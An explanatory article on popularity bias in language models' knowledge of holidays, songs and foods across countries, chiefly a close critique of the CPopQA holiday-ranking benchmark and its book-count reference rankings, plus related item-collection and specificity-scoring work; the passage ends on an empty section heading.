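# Popularity bias in language models' knowledge of holidays, songs and foods across countries, and how ranking tests measure it

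## What popularity bias in cultural knowledge is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about the holidays, songs and foods of some countries better than questions about those of others. They also bring up some countries' items more readily when the user has not named a country. Popularity bias is one name for the tendency behind this, which is to know, prefer or offer widely mentioned items over others that are equally correct or more relevant. A model "knows" something here if it answers correctly when asked. When one culture's items fill the answers and a user would have expected items from their own, the result is called cultural dominance.

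### Items tied to one culture

A culture-specific item is a holiday, song, food, custom or other thing tied to one country or group, often without an exact equivalent elsewhere. Examples include the Fallas of Valencia, a festival at which people burn huge painted figures every March; "Las Mañanitas", which Mexicans sing on birthdays; and Christmas pudding. *Translating culture* (2012), an article on translating between English and Spanish, discusses how to translate "Christmas pudding" into Spanish. A translator can keep the English name, explain that it is a Christmas sweet of candied fruit and brandy, or replace it with *turrón*, the nougat that Spaniards eat at Christmas. Readers may not understand the English name, and *turrón* is a different food.

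The term "culture-specific item" comes from translation studies, and its original definition is stricter than most later ones. In *Itens Culturais-Específicos em Tradução*, the Portuguese version of a 1996 chapter, Franco Aixelá (2013) holds that an item is culture-specific only when it causes a translation problem because the receiving culture lacks it or gives it a different value. His example is the biblical lamb, which is easy to translate from Hebrew into Spanish or English because all three traditions treat the lamb as pure and sacrificial, but is a problem in the languages of Arctic peoples who do not know the animal. An item's status can also change with time. A 1933 Spanish translation of *The Maltese Falcon* italicized the word "golf" as something exotic, but the 1967 and 1992 versions did not italicize it.

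Language-model research adopted the term with a simpler definition. *Cultural Adaptation of Menus* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) defines the items as "concepts that are specific to a particular language or group", without mentioning the audience for the translation. One of its examples is a Chinese dish of vermicelli with minced pork whose name translates literally as "Ants Climbing a Tree". *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates bad translation with a sentence about a woman playing the pipa, a Chinese lute, which becomes a banjo in the English version. This is a small example of popularity bias, since a familiar item replaces the correct one.

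Food also fits loosely into the usual cultural categories. The translation scholar Peter Newmark sorted cultural words into ecology, material culture, social culture, organisations and customs, and gestures and habits, with food under material culture. But Marco, in *The translation of food-related culture-specific items in the COVALT corpus*, points out that food runs through nearly all five, since ingredients come from nature, meals are social occasions and religions have table blessings. When a test reports separate scores for "food" and "customs", the boundary between them is therefore a choice.

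### Where a model's knowledge comes from

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The later stages, called post-training, teach it to follow instructions and behave as its developers want. Both adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Parametric knowledge is what the model can answer from those weights, without looking anything up. A chatbot with web search can answer much more, so anyone testing parametric knowledge has to turn search off.

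Exposure is how often an item's names occur in the training text. It is hard to measure because most companies do not publish that text. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public, and searched all 7.4 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). They counted each entity under all its names but excluded ambiguous names, such as "us" for the United States. Counts of festivals require the same care, since searching only for "Fallas" would miss mentions of the festival under its Valencian name, *Falles*.

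In counts of this kind, a few items always get most of the mentions, while a large number of items, called the long tail, are each mentioned rarely. *Beyond Questions* (2026), a study of what models know, illustrates this pattern with Wikidata, the free database that accompanies Wikipedia. In its sample, 62 percent of entries had fewer than 20 recorded statements and only the top 5 percent had 50 or more. Most of the world's local festivals and dishes are presumably in the tail.

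According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a fact that seldom appears in pretraining data has only a weak effect on a model's weights, and updates from more common material can overwrite it. Post-training can then make the model hedge or decline to answer obscure questions. So a model that gives no answer about a small country's holiday may never have learned about it, or may have been trained not to answer.

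### Three things people call popularity bias

Researchers use the phrase for three different tendencies, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

"Popularity bias" most often means that a model knows popular items better than obscure ones. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work for the claim that models recall facts about popular entities more accurately. *Beyond Questions* found a less uniform pattern. It sorted 600 entities into three levels of popularity and measured recall (the share of the facts that a model produced) and precision (the share of its statements that were right). From the least to the most popular group, DeepSeek V3.2's recall rose from 0.354 to 0.472 and its precision from 0.374 to 0.480. GPT-5.4's recall also rose, from 0.34 to 0.472, but its precision fell from 0.69 to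 0.622, so whether it knows popular entities better depends on the measure used.

Abdallah and colleagues use the phrase differently, to mean *preferring popular items when choosing*. They built multiple-choice questions in which the question and the right answer stayed fixed while the three wrong options became more or less famous, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Claude-4.5-Sonnet, a model from 2025, chose correctly 67.3 percent of the time when the right answer was the most famous option and 58.7 percent when it was the least famous, a clear effect of moderate size. The results for smaller open models are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V2-Lite produced the paper's headline figure, choosing popular wrong answers 66 percent of the time in the hardest setting. But it scored about 31 percent whether the wrong options were famous or picked at random, so fame seems to have changed which mistakes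 it made more than how many.

Their experiment separates choosing from knowing. Five models first answered questions without seeing any options. On the questions each had answered correctly, they then picked the right option only 52 percent of the time when the three wrong options were all more famous. Part of that drop may come from the multiple-choice format rather than fame, but lack of knowledge cannot explain it. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) describes a related shortcut. It uses "popularity bias" for the assumption that the better-known of two things also has the higher value, for instance that the city people mention more has more inhabitants. Models often ranked things this way even when this contradicted numbers they could supply themselves.

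The remaining use is *judging popularity by how often something is mentioned*. Mozafari and colleagues repeatedly asked two OLMo models which of two entities was more popular and built a ranking from the answers. They compared it with exposure using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The larger model's ranking reached 0.795 on average, and Wikipedia page views, compared with the same exposure counts, reached 0.755. These figures show that the judgements match exposure slightly better than page views do, which is a narrower finding than the paper's conclusion that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia.

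The design also inflates the score of every signal tested. For each type of entity, the researchers kept only the 200 most and 200 least mentioned out of 5,000, so a ranking that separated the two groups but ordered each at random would already score about 0.75. Within the groups, the larger model's correlation was 0.509 for popular entities and 0.308 for rare ones. For page views, the correlation among rare entities was only 0.101. Exposure therefore seems to shape a model's popularity rankings, but only loosely among rarely mentioned entities, which include most culture-specific items. None of these experiments compared countries, and applying their results to festivals and dishes relies partly on analogy.

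### Knowing an item and offering it

A model's cultural knowledge is different from its default answer. In a cultural test, knowledge is whether the model can answer when the question names the country. The default is what it answers when the question does not say which country the user has in mind. If a model responds to a request for a birthday song with "Happy Birthday to You", we can't tell from that whether it could explain "Las Mañanitas". Similarly, a model can offer Thanksgiving to someone who asks in Chinese about important holidays and still describe the Mid-Autumn Festival correctly.

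The literature reports both weaknesses. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of how and why model outputs vary, describes models converging on majority populations when a prompt doesn't specify a group. It also cites work in which models do much better on questions about Western countries than on questions about others. A model can have one weakness without the other, and the two have to be judged differently. A question about when Valencia burns its figures has a right answer, so a model's response can be checked. Thousands of answers would fit a request for "a traditional festival dish", and calling a model's pick biased requires some view of what this user, writing in this language, would reasonably have wanted.

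A model that answers direct questions about a culture correctly may still use that knowledge poorly. Yuan and colleagues found a persistent gap between recognising what a culture-specific item means and translating it properly.

### Popular with whom

Popularity is how widely known an item is among a stated group of people. Whether the Fallas festival is popular depends on the group, since almost everyone in Valencia can describe it and most people in Vietnam have probably never heard of it.

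A question about an item's popularity must therefore name both the home country, where the item comes from, and the audience country, where its popularity is judged. *CPopQA* (Jiang and Joshi, 2023), a test that asks models to rank holidays by popularity, calls these the query country and the target country. They can be the same, as in the question of which Spanish holiday is best known in Spain. The correct ranking of Spanish holidays may be quite different in the United States, because Americans hear about the festivals that draw tourists and rarely about the ones that matter most to families.

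Jiang and Joshi's CPopQA has models rank holidays by how well known they are to Americans or Britons, wherever the holidays come from. Badhe and colleagues summarise it as showing that models rank holidays in the United States accurately and do substantially worse on events in regions such as Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia, which makes the audience easy to overlook. A poor score on Nigerian holidays means that the model misjudged how well known they are to Americans or Britons, and the test doesn't measure how well the model would rank them for Nigerians.

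A familiar term can refer to an unfamiliar thing. In *Translating food is translating culture*, Chen and Zhang (2025) showed 22 Australians who knew no Chinese the English subtitles of a food documentary. The subtitles translated yum cha, a sociable Cantonese restaurant meal of many small dishes, as "morning tea", which participants commonly took to mean a mid-morning tea break. Counting "morning tea" in Australian writing would therefore give a large number that doesn't measure yum cha's popularity in Australia.

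An item's home country can also be unclear. Dickins (2012), in *The translation of culturally specific items*, asks whether curry is an Indian dish because it originated in India, or is now also a British one because millions of people in Britain eat it. A test that lists curry only as Indian will mark a model wrong for calling it British, though many Britons would accept that answer.

Most studies estimate how well known something is from page views, database entries or mentions in books, rather than by asking people what they have heard of. Each of these measures attention of some kind, but a worldwide total of page views can be the same for a festival that everyone in one small country looks up and one that a few people in every country look up.

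### Three kinds of test

In a *ranking test*, a model orders a set of items by their popularity in a given audience country, and its order is compared with a reference ranking that is treated as correct. The test can detect a model that judges popularity by how often items are mentioned only if the reference ranking isn't itself based on mention counts. Otherwise, a model with this bias will score highly.

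A *listing test* asks an open question, such as "name ten festivals", and records the model's answers. It can detect a preference for popular items and is the natural way to find a model's default answers. An item's absence from the list doesn't indicate that the model lacks knowledge of it.

A *factual test* uses questions that name the item or the country and have a checkable answer, such as when a holiday falls or what goes into a dish. It can show whether a model knows popular items better than obscure ones. If the test is multiple-choice and includes famous wrong answers, it can also detect a preference for the popular option, but a single wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or preferred the popular option. Abdallah and colleagues could separate the two only because they had also asked the models the same questions without options.

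## CPopQA, a test that ranks holidays by popularity

Jiang and Joshi published CPopQA, a ranking test about public holidays, in 2024, a year after a shorter preprint. It has 9,000 questions covering 457 holidays from 58 countries. Two thirds of the questions list a few holidays from one home country, and the model ranks them by popularity in an audience country, either the United States or the United Kingdom. The other third list countries, and the model ranks them by how popular their holidays are in the United States.

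Jiang and Joshi wanted to know whether a language model picks up statistical patterns scattered across a huge body of text, such as how often books mention one holiday compared with another. A model that did so could help historians and social scientists explore large archives. Counting names in books is a natural measure for that purpose, but a much weaker measure of what people in a country have heard of. Most of the trouble in interpreting CPopQA comes from treating book counts and public familiarity as the same thing.

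### Building the questions

The holidays come from Wikipedia's lists of public holidays by country. Jiang and Joshi chose the five most populous and five least populous countries on each continent, so India and Indonesia appear alongside Greenland and Vatican City. (They mention five continents, which would give 50 countries, but the total of 58 makes more sense if they counted North and South America separately.) Each holiday needed a date and a valid Wikipedia page. Annotators converted the dates to the Gregorian calendar and removed entries that were not holidays, such as the commemoration of an emperor. Jiang and Joshi also merged aliases, so Chinese New Year and Spring Festival count as one item.

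The 457 holidays are spread unevenly across regions, with 23.0 percent from Asia and 10.7 percent from Africa. Indonesia, the United States and India have the most, and Cuba, the Maldives and Algeria have the fewest. The five-item questions use only 271 of the holidays, and the shorter questions use slightly fewer. Jiang and Joshi don't explain why the others were left out.

CPopQA bases its reference ranking on the Google Books Ngram Viewer, which shows how often a word or phrase occurs each year in Google's scanned books. It averages the frequency of each holiday's name from 1800 to 2019, separately for American and British books, and counts the holiday with the higher average as more popular. Books are imperfect evidence of what people know, and the long window adds another limitation because 1850 counts as much as 2010 in the average.

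Jiang and Joshi checked these counts against human judgement on a small scale. They picked five countries at random and for each one took the ten holidays that American books mention most. Six US citizens who grew up in the United States then ranked each set of ten by popularity there. Their average ranking correlated with the book counts, with a Spearman's rho (explained below) of about 0.59.

The paper describes this result as 60 percent consistency, which is easy to misread. Very roughly, a correlation of 0.59 means that the people and the books agreed on which of two holidays was more popular seven times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance. The volunteers saw only each country's most mentioned holidays, so the check gives little reason to trust the order of the rare ones, which were the study's main interest.

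Each question lists two, three or five items. Jiang and Joshi drew 200 questions for each length and repeated the draw five times. They did this for holidays in the United States, for holidays in the United Kingdom and for countries, which gives 9,000 questions. Every prompt began with three solved examples in the same format. Jiang and Joshi used the question wording and model settings that worked best, but they don't say whether they chose them using separate questions, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

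### Scoring an answer

One question in the paper concerns five Chinese holidays and their popularity in the United States. The reference ranking is Spring Festival, Children's Day, Dragon Boat Festival, Lantern Festival, Martyrs' Day. Suppose a model gives the same order except that it moves Children's Day down to fourth place. (This answer is invented for illustration.)

| Holiday | Place in the reference | Place in the answer | Difference | Difference squared |
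|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring Festival | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Children's Day | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Dragon Boat Festival | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lantern Festival | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Martyrs' Day | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

*Exact match*, which the paper calls accuracy, gives credit only if the whole order is right, so this answer fails. Two items can be ordered in two ways, three items in six and five items in 120. A model that guesses will therefore score 50 percent on pairs, 16.7 percent on lists of three and 0.83 percent on lists of five.

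*First-place precision* is the share of answers that put the right item at the top. The invented answer counts as correct because it puts Spring Festival first. Guessing would score 50, 33.3 and 20 percent on lists of two, three and five items.

*Spearman's rho* compares the two orders as a whole. With n items and no ties, the formula is

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of the squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)).

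Here the squared differences add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. Identical orders give a rho of 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and guessing averages 0. Jiang and Joshi convert rho into an error score called *Diff*, equal to (1 − rho)/2, so the invented answer has a Diff of 0.15. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect order, 1 for a complete reversal and an average of 0.5 for guessing. The published figures are averages of Diff over many questions, so the average rho is 1 minus twice the published figure.

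Diff gives no special weight to the top of the list. Swapping either the first two holidays or the last two gives a rho of 0.9 and a Diff of 0.05, although only the swap at the top puts the wrong holiday first.

### How the models of 2022 and 2023 did

Jiang and Joshi tested four models: GPT-3.5 (OpenAI's text-davinci-003), Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and BLOOM, a multilingual model with about 7 billion. For comparison, they also ranked holidays by two simple methods that use no language model, one based on the number of words on each holiday's Wikipedia page and the other on its total search volume in Google Trends from January 2004 to August 2023.

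These are the results for holidays in the United States, with exact match and first place in percent:

| Method | Two items: exact match | Three items: exact match | Three items: Diff | Five items: first place | Five items: exact match | Five items: Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 16.7 | 0.500 | 20.0 | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| Google Trends | 57.0 | 21.4 | 0.441 | 27.3 | 3.3 | 0.419 |
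| Wikipedia length | 59.2 | 28.1 | 0.378 | 46.7 | 2.3 | 0.337 |
| BLOOM | 42.9 | 16.0 | 0.472 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 0.473 |
| LLaMA-7B | 48.2 | 19.9 | 0.427 | 27.8 | 1.1 | 0.461 |
| LLaMA-13B | 51.1 | 17.7 | 0.460 | 24.9 | 1.6 | 0.446 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.8 | 34.6 | 0.305 | 62.0 | 6.6 | 0.267 |

On pairs, no model did as well as Wikipedia length. Each percentage is based on 1,000 questions, so the margin of error is about three points either way. Given that margin, GPT-3.5 did a little better than guessing on pairs. The LLaMA models' results on pairs were indistinguishable from guessing, although Jiang and Joshi write that both models significantly outperform it.

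BLOOM's 42.9 percent is stranger, because a model with no knowledge should get half the pairs right. Perhaps some of its answers were unusable. According to the paper's main text, every model chose the most probable next word at each step, but an appendix lists settings that add randomness, and BLOOM's setting is the highest. If the appendix is correct, the comparison between models wasn't quite fair.

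GPT-3.5 was clearly the best on longer lists. Its Diff on five items was 0.267 (lower is better), which corresponds to an average rho of about 0.47, compared with 0.33 for Wikipedia length and 0.11 or less for the other models. It got the exact order right only 6.6 percent of the time, but that is about eight times the rate of guessing. The British results are similar. Wikipedia length did better on pairs, scoring 61.3 percent to GPT-3.5's 53.5, but GPT-3.5 did better on five items, with a Diff of 0.258 compared with 0.322.

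The six Americans in the human check had a rho of 0.59, which corresponds to a Diff of about 0.21, a little better than GPT-3.5's. The comparison is rough because the ten holidays they ranked were all fairly prominent, which made their task harder in one respect. Still, it suggests that a model with a perfect CPopQA score would predict the book counts better than Americans do, so a perfect score is the wrong goal for a measure of what Americans know.

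Jiang and Joshi report that first-place precision falls noticeably as lists get longer, which is true for LLaMA and BLOOM but not for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's precision rises from 54.8 percent on pairs to 59.3 on lists of three and 62.0 on lists of five, even though the precision expected from random guessing drops from 50 to 20 percent. In the British results, its precision goes from 53.5 percent to 62.6 and then 60.6.

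GPT-3.5 did worse on pairs than its results on longer lists would suggest. Its average rho of 0.47 implies that it put roughly two thirds of the pairs within its five-item lists in the right order, but it got only 54.8 percent right when it saw two holidays alone. The two simple methods each give a holiday one fixed score, so their order doesn't depend on the length of the list, and their results on pairs and longer lists agree to within a few points. The pair format therefore seems to have hidden some of what GPT-3.5 could do, and a reader who saw only the pair scores would conclude that it had learned almost nothing about the ranking. GPT-3.5 may have done better on lists because the solved examples covered more holidays, with fifteen in three lists of five and only six in three pairs. Nobody has tested this explanation.

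CPopQA reports that models place the first and last items more reliably than the ones between, with most confusion at third and fourth place. Part of this is arithmetic, since a middle item has neighbours on both sides with which a model can confuse it. The paper also reports that the larger LLaMA sometimes did worse than the smaller one, and concludes that size doesn't necessarily help. The biggest gap was in first-place precision on three American items, where the smaller model scored 43.1 percent and the larger 36.3. But in the British version of the same test the two were nearly level, at 37.6 and 37.1.

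No one appears to have rerun CPopQA on models from 2025 or 2026, so these scores cover only older models. In the closest recent work, Mozafari and colleagues had models compare people, places, organisations, artworks and products, but not holidays. Abdallah and colleagues measured the probabilities that 22 models assigned to the names of things, and found an average correlation of 0.70 with Wikipedia page views. Newer models therefore probably also encode roughly how well known things are, but this correlation doesn't show how they would score on lists of holidays.

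### Ranking whole countries

Jiang and Joshi added the country questions in the published version. Their 2023 preprint had 459 holidays and 6,000 questions, all about ranking holidays. In its abstract, they wrote that large models "are capable of ranking" rarely mentioned cultural items. In the 2024 abstract, they instead emphasize how far the open models lag behind GPT-3.5.

Jiang and Joshi made the reference ranking by adding up, for each country, the frequencies of all its holidays in American books. The two simple methods, Wikipedia length and Google Trends, got 80.9 and 80.1 percent of pairs right, while GPT-3.5, the best of the models, got 60.9. On five countries, the simple methods had Diffs of 0.221 and 0.225, against 0.353 for GPT-3.5. A model beat one of the simple methods only on first-place precision on five countries, where GPT-3.5 reached 42.1 percent and Google Trends 39.4.

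The reference rankings make this failure look less serious. In one published example, the correct order is Mexico, Fiji, Greenland, the Solomon Islands, India. A model that put India second would lose marks, though it is hard to believe that Americans know the holidays of the Solomon Islands better than those of India, or Greenland's better than either. A country's sum may mostly reflect whether its list contains holidays with common English names. The published Fijian example includes New Year's Day and Palm Sunday, which American books often mention without referring to Fiji.

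Adding up frequencies also favours countries with longer lists of holidays. If the simple methods' country scores are also sums, they may favour the same countries, which would help explain why these methods did so much better on countries than on single holidays. The paper doesn't explain how those scores were calculated.

### When one name covers several holidays

The same difficulty affects the questions about single holidays. In one example, the model must rank five Indian holidays by their popularity in the United States, and the reference ranking is Independence Day, Accession Day, Bihu, Day of Ashura, Gandhi Jayanti. The top item is India's Independence Day, on 15 August. But "Independence Day" in an American book usually means the Fourth of July, and Jiang and Joshi describe no step that separates the two.

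The published frequencies suggest that the count includes every use of the phrase "Independence Day", whichever country's holiday it refers to. India's Independence Day has an average frequency of 4.07, in units of one ten-millionth on the paper's scale, compared with 5.78 for New Year's Day and 1.11 for Chinese New Year, including its other name. India became independent in 1947, so 147 of the 220 years in the average came before the holiday existed. It would be very surprising if American books still mentioned it nearly four times as often as Chinese New Year on average. References to the Fourth of July as "Independence Day" would easily explain the number.

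Merging aliases solves the problem of one holiday with several names, but not of several holidays sharing a name, which is common among public holidays. The CPopQA paper points out that Labor Day falls on 1 May in China and in September in the United States, which is why the dataset gives countries and dates for its items. Adding a date doesn't change the count of the words "Labor Day", though. "Children's Day", second in the Chinese example, has the same problem, because American Protestant churches have held their own Children's Day in June since the nineteenth century.

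Gandhi Jayanti, the public holiday for Gandhi's birthday, is at the other end of the Indian list. An American author may well write "Gandhi's birthday" instead, which a search for the Indian name would miss. The reference ranking puts the day behind Accession Day, which marks the accession of Jammu and Kashmir to India. A model that placed Gandhi Jayanti second and otherwise followed the reference would get a rho of 0.4 and a Diff of 0.3, which is worse than GPT-3.5's average, even though many people would find its ranking more plausible than the reference.

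These errors may not always lower a model's score. If a model ranks India's Independence Day first merely because the phrase is common in American writing, it gets full credit, because the reference ranking contains the same error. Ranking by Wikipedia length doesn't benefit in this way when it uses the article on India's own holiday. This difference might explain some of GPT-3.5's lead in first-place precision on long lists, which are more likely to include at least one very common name. Testing this would require scoring the questions with shared names separately, and the paper doesn't report those scores.

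Researchers can avoid at least part of the problem by changing how they count. Mozafari and colleagues dropped ambiguous names before they searched their training data. *How Well Do LLMs Identify Cultural Unity in Diversity?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later study that Jiang co-wrote, used another method. Its test covers 285 items of clothing and food from ten countries and asks, for instance, whether an American bridal veil is closer in use and meaning to a *honggaitou*, the veil of a Chinese bride, or to a cheongsam, a Chinese dress. To estimate how common each item was, the researchers searched Google for its name together with the name of its country. Applied to holidays, this method would keep most pages about the Fourth of July out of India's total. It would also miss every page that discusses an Indian festival without naming India, and the totals would still count web pages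 rather than people.

The prompt is about how popular Indian holidays are in the United States and doesn't mention how often their names appear in books, so a model can lose points by answering the question as written. This matters little if the goal is only to see whether a model can predict the frequency of a string in books, in which case "Independence Day" belongs at the top.

### Two audiences that nearly agree

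CPopQA can hardly show whether a model adjusts its answer to the audience, because the reference rankings for its two audience countries, the United States and Britain, are so similar. They agree on 93.0 percent of pairs. Rankings of five items are identical in 39.2 percent of cases, and the average Diff between the two countries is only 0.061, which means a rho of about 0.88. A model that answered every American question with the exact British order would therefore have a Diff of 0.061, far better than any score in the study. The British questions nearly repeat the American ones and add little independent evidence.

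CPopQA also does not measure how important a holiday is in its home country. Gandhi Jayanti, for example, is a national holiday across India but can rank last of five in American books. Jiang and Joshi used English books because holidays all over the world have English names and Google sorts its English books by country of publication. This choice was practical, but it leaves out every audience that reads mainly in another language, as well as English-speaking audiences such as Nigeria's.

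The word "popularity" is also ambiguous. Jiang and Joshi define it as social visibility, but neither the question in the prompt nor the published account of the human check gives this definition, and in everyday English a popular holiday is one that people like. YouGov's *Thanksgiving fame & popularity tracker*, a quarterly survey of several thousand US adults, measures separately whether people have heard of the holiday (fame) and whether they like it (popularity). The difference could matter for a day such as Martyrs' Day, which people may know well but not enjoy. Asking which holiday more Americans have heard of would have avoided the ambiguity.

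### Small countries and distant continents

Jiang and Joshi separated CPopQA's pair questions about holidays that at least ten countries share from those about holidays specific to one country. They found that models tended to be more accurate on country-specific holidays when the home country had a large population than when it had a small one, which is the paper's finding most relevant to popularity bias. They conclude that models struggle with the statistics of under-represented cultures.

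They may be right, since a model's training data will contain less about the holidays of a tiny country. But the reference ranking is also weakest there. When books rarely mention either of two holidays, a handful of passages can determine which ranks as more popular, and even a well-informed model would have trouble predicting the result. The gap also comes from the pair questions, on which only GPT-3.5 did better than guessing overall. If LLaMA was above 50 percent on the holidays of large countries, it must have been below 50 percent elsewhere, and lack of knowledge alone doesn't push a model below chance.

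Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they divided their matching questions by how often the web mentions the items. GPT-3.5 was less accurate on the least mentioned third than on the most mentioned third, even though the prompt listed who used each item, on what occasions and with what meaning. The correct answers came from annotated features, not counts, so noisy counts can't have made them wrong. This supports the idea that rarely mentioned items are harder for models, although the questions covered clothing and food and didn't test whether models can judge popularity.

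The results by continent are more doubtful. On five-item lists for the American audience, GPT-3.5's errors were smallest for holidays from Oceania and largest for those from Asia. Jiang and Joshi compare this with the Inglehart–Welzel map, which groups countries by people's answers to surveys about values and places Australia and New Zealand with the United States. They suggest that GPT-3.5 may be able to identify how close cultures are to one another.

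GPT-3.5's rankings matched American book counts better for some continents than for others, but the study did not ask the model about cultural closeness, and there are more mundane explanations. Holidays in Oceania often have ordinary English names, whereas many Asian holidays are spelled several ways in English books, which makes their counts less reliable. Breaking down the Wikipedia method's results by continent would be a useful check. If that method also did best on Oceania and worst on Asia, the pattern would probably come from the reference ranking and would reveal little about GPT-3.5.

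North America doesn't fit the proposed pattern well. The authors suggest this is because most of its holidays from outside the United States come from small countries, such as Belize and Greenland. But Oceania is also made up largely of small countries, and GPT-3.5 did best there, so the same reasoning counts against the pattern in Oceania.

The later evidence doesn't support the theory either. Li and colleagues compared questions that stayed within Eastern or Western cultures with questions that crossed between them. When the prompt gave only the names of the items, GPT-3.5 did about equally well on both. When it also listed their features, median accuracy was higher on the cross-cultural questions. Li and colleagues call the influence of cultural proximity weak. Matching clothes and dishes is a different task from ranking holidays, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but the continent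 pattern in CPopQA has no support beyond the original study.

### A mistaken summary in a 2026 survey

CPopQA's results don't support either claim in Badhe and colleagues' summary, that models rank US holidays accurately and that they do much worse on events in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. The test includes US holidays, but Jiang and Joshi report no separate score for them. "Accurately" also overstates performance on a test where the best model got 6.6 percent of five-item lists entirely right.

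The results don't support the regional half of the summary either. The only geographical breakdown is by continent and covers only GPT-3.5, with no figures for Southeast Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. Badhe and colleagues also cite CPopQA for the claim that models omit or invent items from under-represented regions. A ranking test can't reveal such omissions because the prompt supplies every item.

The closest result to the one the survey describes is the gap between populous and less populous countries, which doesn't match the survey's regional division. Nigeria and Indonesia have the largest populations in the two regions the survey names, so both are among the populous countries, on whose holidays the models did better.

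## Choosing the items and measuring how popular they are

Anyone who builds a ranking test has to choose its items and decide which order counts as correct. For CPopQA, Jiang and Joshi took holidays from Wikipedia's lists of public holidays and ranked them by how often books mention them. Many of the test's problems come from those two decisions. Other sources of items and other measures of popularity are available, but all of them have gaps.

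### Where to find items

Wikipedia's lists are free and sorted by country. But a list of public holidays includes only days a government has declared. A list of American federal holidays leaves out Halloween, for example, and national lists often leave out regional festivals.

Music charts are the obvious source for songs. They record what people bought or streamed in a given week, so they favour recent releases and miss songs that people mostly sing themselves, such as "Las Mañanitas". Recipe collections may similarly miss dishes that people learn by watching a parent cook, and a collection in English may adapt foreign dishes to the ingredients sold in British or American shops.

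Local contributors can supply items that nobody has written about, but they cost more, and a small group will mostly know the customs of its own region, religion and generation.

### How SCALE finds items that are scarcely online

Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026) combined several of these sources in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*. Their SCALE repository lists named items from 29 countries in 20 languages. Its seven topics include cuisine, clothing, and holidays and festivals, but not songs.

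Stepanyan and colleagues started with Wikidata, where a program can collect every entry of a chosen type. For holidays, they used the types "holiday", "public holiday" and "federal holiday", so the search could miss an event that Wikidata's volunteers had classified only as a festival. They found that Wikidata had gaps for many non-Western countries and was most complete in English, whichever country an item came from.

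Next they asked a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, for 30 items that were not yet on a country's list. They did this ten times for each country and topic, adding each batch to the list of items to avoid, which gave up to 300 candidates. Models sometimes produce plausible items that don't exist, so people had to check the results. The budget covered only the 30 percent of each list with the lowest "web search popularity", and Stepanyan and colleagues acknowledge that the other 70 percent may contain errors. The Google service they used returns matching web pages and an estimate of how many there are, so their ranking probably reflects how many web pages mention an item, not how often people search for it.

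Three annotators from the country judged each checked item, and one "yes" was enough to keep it. This rule helps keep dishes known in only one region, but it also lets mistakes through. If each annotator independently accepted 10 percent of invented items, about 27 percent of the invented items would be kept.

People in nine countries (Brazil, Germany, Ghana, Japan, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the United States) supplied the items that were hardest to find online. They contributed only to the thinly documented topics of cuisine, clothing, and holidays and festivals. Landmarks and historical events made up about 90 percent of everything collected. They added roughly 200 items per topic that the other methods had missed.

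These additions are hard to use in a ranking test, because an item that hardly appears online has almost no page views or mentions to count. A researcher who wants to rank it will probably have to ask people whether they know it. SCALE also uses one main language per country, such as Hindi for India and English for Nigeria, so the names that Tamil or Yoruba speakers use may be missing.

### Scoring how specific an item is to one country

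Some items on a country's list will be common elsewhere too. Ohashi and Iyatomi (2026), in *Conceptual Cultural Index*, propose a score for this. They give a language model a sentence describing a custom or event and ask how common or familiar it is in each of several countries, from 0 to 1. They average the answers over three runs and then calculate

CCI = (score for the home country) − (average score for the other countries).

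The formula is CCI = p_h − (sum of p_c over every country in *C* except *h*) / (|C| − 1), where *h* is the home country, *C* is the set of all countries and p_c is the averaged score of country *c*. A value near 1 means the custom is specific to the home country, a value near 0 means it is equally common everywhere, and a value near −1 means it is common in the other countries but not in the home country.

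In an invented example, China is the home country for a family meal at the Lunar New Year, and the model gives China 1.0, South Korea 0.9, Japan 0.1 and the United States 0.2. The other three countries average 0.4, so the index is 0.6. If Brazil and France, at 0.1 each, replace South Korea and Japan, the average drops to 0.13 and the index rises to 0.87. The index depends heavily on which countries are compared, so anyone who reports it should list them.

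Ohashi and Iyatomi tested the index on 400 sentences that GPT-5 wrote and they checked, half about Japanese customs and half about ordinary events. With the open model gpt-oss-20b, the median sentence about Japanese customs scored 0.82 when Japan was compared with Brazil, France and the United States, and 0.70 when China and South Korea replaced Brazil and France. For this model, the index was no better at telling the two kinds of sentence apart than asking the model directly how specific each sentence was to Japan. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the index scored 0.956 and the direct question scored 0.963. The index did help two smaller models specialized in Japanese, raising one model's score from 0.842 to 0.945 and the other's from 0.768 to 0.908.

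The index is least useful for obscure items. The prompt includes an instruction to answer with a middle value such as 0.50 if unsure. A village festival unfamiliar to the model could therefore get 0.50 for every country and an index of 0, the same index as taking milk out of the refrigerator. A low score can mean that an item is widespread or that the model has no information about it, and a person from the country has to check which.

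### Clichés and lopsided lists

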